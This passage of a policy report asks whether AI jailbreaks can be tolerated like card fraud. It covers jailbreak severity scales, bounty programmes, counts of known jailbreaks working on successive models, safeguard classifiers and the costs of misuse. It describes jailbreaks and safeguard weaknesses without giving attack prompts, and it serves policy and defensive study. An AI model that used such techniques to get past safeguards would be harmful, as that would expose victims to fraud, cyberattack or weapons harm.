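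The Act gives makers a reason to care about losses that their licences had pushed onto customers, although compensation for victims comes from other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It has two likely weak points. First, makers of most ordinary products can assess their own compliance, so buyers will see a mark of conformity on good and bad products alike, and the Act's effect depends heavily on how often the authorities check. Second, a ban on selling products with known flaws could tempt a maker not to look for them. The Act requires regular security tests to prevent this, but it does not say how thoroughly a firm must search now that an AI model can report thousands of possible flaws.

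The United States has moved the other way. In 2023, the Biden administration called for a law to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass one. Russian intelligence used an update from the software firm SolarWinds to break into government agencies and companies in 2020, and Surnow cites the firm's escape from liability as a sign of how unsettled the law is. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security but dropped the case in November 2025.

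Federal purchasing rules have loosened too. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to make the government's software suppliers submit evidence of secure development for checking. In January 2026, the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect signed statements from their suppliers and let each agency decide. The government has been stricter with its own agencies, and a 2026 CISA directive tells them to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

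## The case that AI misuse can be managed as an ordinary loss

Some AI developers and security specialists want to handle jailbreaks much as the software industry handles flaws. Developers would grade each jailbreak, fix the worst ones quickly and accept that others will remain. The issue became urgent in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, because of one reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

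Supporters of managing AI misuse as an ordinary loss argue that no model can resist every jailbreak, and that most jailbreaks give attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They add that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and that other people can stop much of the harm after a model gives a dangerous answer.

### Why nobody promises perfect resistance

A model learns when to refuse from examples, but training covers only some of the endless ways to word a request, so the model will sometimes answer one it should refuse. In its first statement on the export controls, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that by the end of June the company was calling full robustness "probably impossible". It also describes a proof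 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt.

The proof shows that some prompt will always work, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how useful the answer would be. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concedes that every model is vulnerable in principle but argues that strong defences can keep successful attacks to a minimum. The impossibility of perfect resistance is therefore a reason to accept some jailbreaks, but it does not determine how many.

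*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets the more modest goal of making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that most attackers give up or fail. Developers can place several defences in a row. If each of five layers stops 90 percent of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets through. But if one attack in 100 exploits a weakness that all five layers share, about one in 100 gets through, or 1,000 times as many. ARI concedes that extra layers do not raise the risk of punishment, so an attacker who fails may try again.

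### What attackers gain and defenders would lose

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a jailbreak gives no uplift, blocking it protects nobody. Anthropic said the June jailbreak gave little, if any, uplift. Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could reproduce the same demonstrations, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

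Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. In an open letter quoted by SC Media, the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the jailbreak had only let people review code for security problems, which they did not count as an offensive ability. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy. Kahn (2026) reports that she still thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

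Some of these people may have had a commercial interest in getting the model back, but their point about defenders is sound. Mozilla used a closely related model to fix Firefox flaws that an attacker could also have searched for.

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should always block the first, which includes writing ransomware, and allow the last, which includes debugging and installing patches. Either side might make the requests in the middle two groups, high-risk and low-risk. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and only that person's identity and authorisation distinguish the job from a crime. A classifier usually can't verify either from the request. Fable 5 therefore blocks the high-risk group until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, and blocks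 many low-risk requests as a precaution.

The claim that most jailbreaks give little uplift is less well supported. The evidence from June concerns only one jailbreak. Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that normally only top experts could find, and a jailbreak that unlocked that ability would give more than a little uplift.

### Stopping harm after the model has answered

Eric Rescorla, whose 2004 paper doubted the value of hunting for software flaws, makes a similar argument about AI in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). He calls safeguards "modestly effective" on models that a company runs on its own computers. Sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Rescorla concludes that policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani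 and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), where they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

A criminal who uses a model to write a fake invoice still needs someone to pay it, and a bank that checks the payee's name may stop the payment. An intruder who finds a software flaw still needs a machine whose owner has not patched it. Defences like these work whichever model the attacker used, and also when the attacker used no AI.

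Defenders are far from ready. In October, Anthropic launched a programme that sends engineers and its strongest models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks, and it began offering free security scans to open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). In the same announcement, it admitted that its earlier work with partners had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so they will stay exposed for some time. Rescorla thinks the current situation favours attackers and may continue to do so.

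### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers who can't fix everything need a way to decide what to fix first. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to develop it, according to Quartz (2026). The scale takes its basic idea from CVSS, the software industry's severity score. It is mainly meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in the same terms.

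An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
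| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

*The four axes of the draft scale.*

The assessor scores capability gain first. A technique that produces many false leads scores lower, because the attacker still needs an expert to sort them. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records the jailbreak as CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

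The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it, which prevents a developer from downplaying an awkward result after scoring. A single very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher level even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. So can the lack of a quick fix, or a jailbreak that is much worse when combined with others.

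According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic responded to the June jailbreak by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When a developer hosts its own model, a fix like this protects all users at once and avoids the long delays that make software patches unreliable. But it blocks one technique and may not stop the next. Anthropic also promised selected government partners earlier access to some future models.

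Developers can also look for patterns of misuse. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests. It is meant for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, and the data stay in the customer's own cloud. Banks do something similar when they compare a purchase with a cardholder's usual spending.

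### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, let attackers take control of many systems over the internet. It was in Log4j, a free tool that many programs use to record their activity. Anthropic's draft describes hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times.

Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can. The jailbreak gets a serious score because the attacker gains a way into systems around the world that nobody knows to defend. If the model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

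According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. This is a sensible way for a developer to decide which jailbreak to fix first. An engineer who spent a week blocking searches for Log4Shell would prevent almost no harm, because information about it is already widely available.

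### A baseline that moves

The same rule makes the scale a poor measure of how dangerous AI misuse is becoming. An example with invented numbers shows the problem.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With freely available tools | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| With a jailbroken leading model | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Uplift from the jailbreak | 30 | 20 | 5 |

*Successful break-ins per 100 attempts.*

The uplift falls from 30 to 5, so the jailbreak's score for capability gain should fall too. Attackers who don't use the leading model now succeed six times as often as before, but someone who saw only the scores would think the situation was improving.

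Open-weight models make this a practical worry. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested several models with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44 percent of them, while every leading closed model did so for less than 16 percent. Rescorla writes that the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leaders. A jailbreak that scores high today could therefore score zero within a year, even if nobody has made anything safer.

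Developers can also use a rival's weak safeguards to excuse their own. Suppose attackers can jailbreak two models to get the same dangerous help. The draft measures capability gain against other publicly available tools, so each developer could point to the other's model and score the gain from its own jailbreak as zero. Neither would prevent much harm by acting alone, but they might prevent a lot by acting together. Chip cards spread slowly for a similar reason.

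Card fraud rates are easier to compare over time than CJS scores. A loss of seven cents per $100 means roughly the same thing in 2012 and 2024, so a rise in the rate is easy to see. CJS scores from different years are comparable only if the assessor also records what other tools could do at the time.

### Who keeps the score

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about one jailbreak. CNAS quotes the company as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that does not unlock a wide range of prohibited behaviour, but officials took it seriously enough to restrict the model. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, while Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

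A shared scale should make such disputes easier to settle, but only if people trust whoever applies it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that companies that own the scale for their own models will face the same doubts as software vendors that score their own flaws. It prefers an independent owner such as OWASP, a non-profit group that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Maintainers of open-source software gave far fewer flaws a high or critical rating than Claude did, which may reflect self-interest, better knowledge of their own code, or both.

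The rule against lowering a level is of limited help because it applies only after the assessor has scored the axes, and the hardest judgement comes earlier. A developer that sincerely believes other tools can do the same thing will score capability gain at zero and never consider the other three axes.

Even a fair severity score can be a poor guide to which problems matter most. According to Resilient Cyber, research has shown that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS score alone is no better than choosing at random. The newsletter adds that a jailbreak matters much more on a model that controls a company's working systems than on a customer service chatbot. The CJS draft grades the technique and leaves such differences to the assessor's judgement.

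The draft also covers only cyberattacks. It leaves out fraud and scams without a cyber element, and it does not grade jailbreaks that unlock help with biological or chemical weapons.

### A rival set of axes

CNAS proposed four different axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
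| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS's axes can cover biology and other fields as well as hacking. The depth axis is important because a jailbreak that lasts for one response may give an attacker a paragraph of advice, while one that lasts through a long task could let the model carry out much of an attack. Anthropic's draft explains more precisely how to turn assessors' answers into a level.

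The moving baseline affects CNAS's scale too, because it puts "already-available capabilities" at the low end of what a jailbreak can unlock. The larger difference is that CNAS would have two government bodies do the scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive new reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so they could see when two developers were each using the other as an excuse.

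CNAS also matches the response to the severity of the case. A developer might patch the jailbreak in a less serious case, but in a more serious one it might rework its safeguards, limit access to people whose identity it has verified, or withdraw the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. The June order skipped most of these steps. A government assessor would also have conflicts of interest, because the National Security Agency has its own reason to keep some techniques secret, as it does with software flaws.

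### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A scale is useful only if people report what they find. A 2025 report by Anthropic already listed bug bounties and rapid response among the safeguards. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak, and that both run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform many firms use to receive reports of flaws.

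People who find flaws in AI models have less influence than those who find flaws in software, who can set a deadline for a fix and then publish. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. A deadline would give developers a reason to move faster, but publishing an unfixed jailbreak could let people with no technical skill use it.

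A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable as long as nobody else finds it, but a bounty with a confidentiality rule can then lower a jailbreak's severity score before the developer has fixed anything.

Vassilev's proof implies that bounties will never use up the supply of jailbreaks, though bounties may make jailbreaks scarcer. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws that began at Mozilla, tested jailbreaks it already knew about on successive Claude models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count could rise, because the June suspension cut the test short.

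### From one company's draft to an industry proposal

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, the main development since July. Ferreira describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum has listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of those companies were already working on the July draft, so the Forum's proposal mainly adds Meta and OpenAI.

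That is wider support than a single company's draft had, but it still comes from developers whose own products the system would grade. The list also leaves out the makers of some models with weak safeguards. One is the maker of Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI broke cheaply, as it did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

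### Signs of a tolerated-loss regime

Grading and patching already resemble a tolerated-loss regime in some ways. Developers openly acknowledge that jailbreaks will recur, and they are building routines to deal with them. The jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about, and the old one that still worked on DeepSeek's new model, show that some known weaknesses survive from one release to the next.

Outsiders also bear some of the harm. All four CJS axes describe what an attacker gets, and none covers who is harmed. A hospital whose systems fail after an attack has no part in the scoring and may never learn that a jailbreak was involved.

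The AI industry still has no figure for the losses that misuse causes. A card network knows how much thieves took, but a CJS level only estimates what an attacker could do with a jailbreak. The software industry has begun to list the flaws that attackers use, and a similar list of jailbreaks would show whether those with high CJS levels are the ones that do harm.

The evidence that countermeasures go unused varies by company. DeepSeek released a new model that was vulnerable to a publicly known jailbreak. By contrast, Anthropic made the classifiers on Fable 5 stricter than those on earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

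## The case that AI misuse is not like card fraud

The card industry can live with fraud because each theft is small and reversible, most thefts are independent, and the industry counts them. The losses also fall mainly on members of the card system: banks, shops and cardholders. Several economists, AI researchers and biosecurity researchers describe dangers from AI that meet few or none of these conditions. A report by Bengio and colleagues supplies much of the evidence, although it recommends no policies.

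### Losses with no limit and no refund

A stolen card's limit caps what a thief can spend, but the damage from a contagious disease has no such cap. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world $12.5 trillion in lost output by 2024, about 370 times worldwide card fraud losses in 2022.

Biosecurity researchers worry about how many people could start a pandemic on purpose. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt of MIT argued that if scientists identified a virus capable of causing a pandemic and published its genome, thousands of people would have the skills to make it. Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford wrote that chatbots could add to the danger by letting more people attempt an attack, and that specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules could increase the harm an expert can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which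 only 3 percent had any safeguards.

A bank can refund a fraudulent charge, but AI misuse can cause deaths and lesser harms that are also permanent. In 2026, Anthropic reported that suspected Russian spies using its models had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. People often keep an identity number for life, while a bank can replace a stolen card number in days. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never get every copy deleted.

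Releasing a model can also be irreversible. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model keep it.

### One flaw in every copy

A stolen card number gives a thief access to one account, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model generally works on every other copy with the same safeguards. Anyone who learns the jailbreak can use it the same day. It may also work on other models. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses.

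Attackers can also turn a company's own AI agent against it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect thousands of businesses at once.

Suppose 10,000 businesses run AI agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious break-in every year. If the break-ins are independent, about 100 businesses suffer one in a typical year, and the number almost never exceeds 150. If every break-in comes from a single flaw in a model they all use, all 10,000 businesses suffer one in the same year, once in 100 years, and none do in the other 99. Both cases average 100 break-ins a year, but the yearly total is predictable enough to budget for only in the first case.

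Adding more AI to check the first AI may help less than it seems to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that AI systems that check other AI systems can have the same blind spots and create false confidence. The warning is about companies that use AI agents without verifying what the agents do, but a safety classifier could also miss the same disguised requests as the model it protects.

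However, a developer that hosts its own model can fix every copy at once, and a fraudster with a jailbreak must still find victims and collect their money, which limits how quickly the damage can grow. This limit is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe.

### What ten years of records would show

Economists call losses heavy-tailed when rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. Such losses are hard to manage by experience. In an invented example, one industry suffers a million independent frauds a year of $1,000 each, while another faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Both lose $1 billion a year on average, but in most years the second industry has no losses to learn from.

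| | Frequent frauds | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each loss | $1,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected number a year | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss a year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Average yearly loss in ten years of records | Usually between $999.7 million and $1,000.3 million | 99% chance of zero; 1% chance of $100 billion or more |

An industry that relied on ten years of its own records would always misjudge the expected loss from the catastrophe. There is a 99 percent chance (0.999 to the tenth power) that the catastrophe does not happen in that time, and the industry would then estimate the loss at zero. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, it would estimate the loss at $100 billion a year or more, which is at least 100 times too high.

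Suppose that a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would halve either loss. It would save each industry an average of $500 million a year, so both should buy it. The first industry would see within a year that it had half a million fewer frauds. The second would probably look back on ten years without a loss and decide that the safeguard would be a waste of money. If it bought the safeguard anyway, another ten years without a loss would not show whether the safeguard had worked.

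Years without the catastrophe give the industry very little evidence about how likely it is. An analyst might think its yearly chance is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a hundred, which would make the expected loss $1 billion or $10 billion a year. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise the analyst's confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 52 percent.

Real estimates of this kind have to come from judgement. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected no model to do that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts thought that safeguards on models,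 together with checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could lower the risk to 0.4 percent.

Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Even if the yearly chance were 1.5 percent, there would be an 86 percent chance of no such epidemic in ten years. These forecasts could be far too high or too low, and the next ten years are unlikely to show which.

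### Victims outside the contract

The people who set the rules for card payments at least have contracts with many of the people who lose money to fraud. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that those who cause the social harms of AI are generally not those who suffer them. Their main examples are residents who pay more for electricity because of nearby data centres and artists whose work companies use to train models. They also count cyberattacks and catastrophes among AI's possible externalities.

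Surnow expects small and foreign firms to bear the heaviest losses from cyberattacks, since they may lack access to the best defensive models or the staff to use them. An attack might cost a large company millions but could bankrupt a small one.

A very large loss would fall mostly on outsiders even if a court held the developer fully liable. A developer with $50 billion could pay at most 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss. If it considered only its own money, it would value the safeguard in the example at $25 million a year and leave it out because it costs $200 million, even though it is worth $500 million to society. A developer's own expected financial loss is therefore a poor guide to how much it should spend on safeguards, though reputation, law and conscience may push it to do more.

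### What is known about losses so far

Most public information about AI misuse comes from developers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains case studies of data extortion, of ransomware that its maker sold to other criminals, and of North Koreans who used AI to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the extortion scheme targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. The criminal demanded six-figure ransoms from some of them. Ransom demands don't measure losses, because some victims refuse to pay and others spend far more than the ransom on recovery.

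Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes larger thefts. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

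Another member used Claude to develop a shop for stolen card details. If a buyer spends money with one of those cards, the bank will record the loss as ordinary card fraud, with no record that AI played a part. Card fraud figures therefore already include some losses from AI misuse.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year studied to 56 percent in the second.

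This increase may partly reflect better detection. Guru and colleagues also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample is not random. About 69 percent of these accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The scores measure risk, not how much money anyone lost.

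Criminals also sell access to jailbroken models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal was advertising such a hacking service by June 2026. An advertisement shows that the seller expects customers, but not how many people buy the service or how they use it.

Fraud with fake voices and videos has caused some large known losses. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Smaller cases are harder to count. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims may stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. In one study they cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time, so some victims may never learn that AI was involved.

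The best figures on fake sexual images come from surveys. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. This figure leaves out anyone who does not know that such images of them exist. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women. Most of this harm is fear, shame and damage to relationships, which have no agreed monetary value.

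| What people measure | Who measures it | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | Anthropic | Misuse it did not detect, and victims' losses |
| Reported incidents involving AI | The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Incidents that victims keep secret or do not connect with AI |
| People who say someone made sexual images of them | Academic researchers | Victims who do not know, and the severity of the harm |

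No one can watch how people use open-weight models on their own computers, so investigators usually discover misuse there only by tracing an attack back to the model.

Even a complete list of cases would not show what AI misuse costs, because many of the crimes would have happened without AI. A useful figure would count only the losses that AI added. Bengio and colleagues think that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, since it is clearly capable of both and several sources have reported criminals using it. They think it probably played a smaller part in the rise in stolen data and passwords.

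### How insurers respond

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate losses that others ignore. But many policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for an AI failure without having charged for the risk. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 silent cover accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

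Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use of AI by the customer. Insurers sometimes exclude risks because they cannot estimate them, so neither exclusion shows that claims are already high.

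Other firms sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re began insuring the performance of AI systems in 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's introduced a policy that covers businesses against claims over mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and so has an interest in a larger market.

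These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI. A pensioner who sends money to a scammer cannot claim on them, because the scammer has no insurance and the model's developer may owe the pensioner nothing. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Insurance can encourage crime, because criminals may demand a higher ransom from a victim they know is insured.

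They want insurers to cover more AI risks, but advise them for now to exclude losses from shared failures, which start at the company supplying the model. Lloyd's took a similar approach to cyberattacks in 2022, when it told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

The earlier example shows why insurers avoid such losses. A fair premium for the $1 trillion catastrophe would be $1 billion a year, the same as for the million frauds. After ten years, the insurer would have collected $10 billion, or 1 percent of what it would owe if the catastrophe happened. It would need the other 99 percent available from the first day, which no private insurer has. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could just about cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, they expect governments to provide most of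 the money.

The indirect losses could be larger. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and costs the American economy several trillion over five years, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Something like this happened after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the market for terrorism insurance collapsed and major building projects stopped until the government intervened.

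### The evidence for ordinary crime

Critics of this comparison with catastrophes can point to how criminals have used AI so far. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up Anthropic's cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Bengio and colleagues likewise found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for publication, so typical misuse is probably less serious.

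Most single losses from ordinary cybercrime may hurt the victim but are small compared with the economy. Surnow lists ransoms of $4.4 million, paid by the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and $19 million, paid by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. But North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. These attacks did not necessarily involve AI, but they show that cybercrime losses were already far more uneven than those from card fraud.

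The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts on the troubleshooting test that the Forecasting Research Institute used. But the test consists of written questions, and a novice making a weapon would also have to obtain equipment and materials, then carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts think these obstacles still stop most people.

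A few studies have compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, the early ones found little or no difference, but they were small and used models that are now outdated. Anthropic later found that models without safeguards substantially helped with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), pointed the other way. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

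So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and it tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. It is still good evidence that a model's high scores on written tests do not guarantee that it can make novices competent in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who need less practical help and might gain more from expert advice.

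Another objection to the heavy-tail argument is that multiplying an enormous loss by a probability nobody can check can justify almost any safeguard. In the $1 trillion example, changing the assumed chance from one in a thousand to one in a million would cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $1 million a year. The $200 million safeguard would then be a bad purchase.

Laboratory trials, tests of safeguards and forecasts can narrow the range of estimates, but they are unlikely to settle the question before developers and governments have to decide. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The record of ordinary crime does not resolve the dilemma, since it would probably contain no catastrophes whether the yearly chance of one was one in a thousand or one in a million.

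### Two classes of misuse

The comparison with card fraud seems reasonable for some kinds of misuse and poor for others.

| | AI-written scam | Fake sexual image | Large data theft | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss limited? | Usually | To one victim, but severe | Sometimes | No |
| Can someone reverse it? | Often, if a bank refunds the victim | Rarely | Only in part | No |
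| Are cases independent? | Mostly | Mostly | Less so when firms share a supplier | No, because one case leads to others |
| Can people count it? | In part | In part | In part | Not before it happens |
| Who bears it? | The victim or a bank | The victim | The firm, its customers and the public | Everyone |

A developer could reasonably manage AI-written scams as card companies manage fraud if someone counted the losses and whoever chose the level of security had to pay for them. Neither is true at present. Money cannot undo the harm to a victim of AI-generated sexual images, so a low average cost would be a weak reason to tolerate such images, even though they do not threaten society as a pandemic would. Many large cyberattacks are ordinary crimes, but the losses from one that spread through a shared supplier or shut down a power grid could exceed what insurers can pay.

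Developers can't use past losses to judge how much protection against a pandemic is justified. They have to decide before anyone has suffered a loss, based on what their models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 did so even though nobody had shown that their models would help a novice.

Fraud and more dangerous misuse are harder to treat differently when the same weakness allows both. A fraudster may use a universal jailbreak only to write more convincing messages, but someone else could use it to ask about a virus. A developer that left the jailbreak open because losses from fraud were small would also be accepting the larger danger, unless separate defences blocked the biological questions. With an open-weight model, users can remove those defences too, so the developer has to judge the worst misuse before it releases the model.

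## How well AI safeguards hold and what they cost legitimate users

An industry can be said to tolerate misuse only if it could prevent more of it without unacceptable sacrifices. Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of how large those sacrifices are, because Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

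### How the safeguards work

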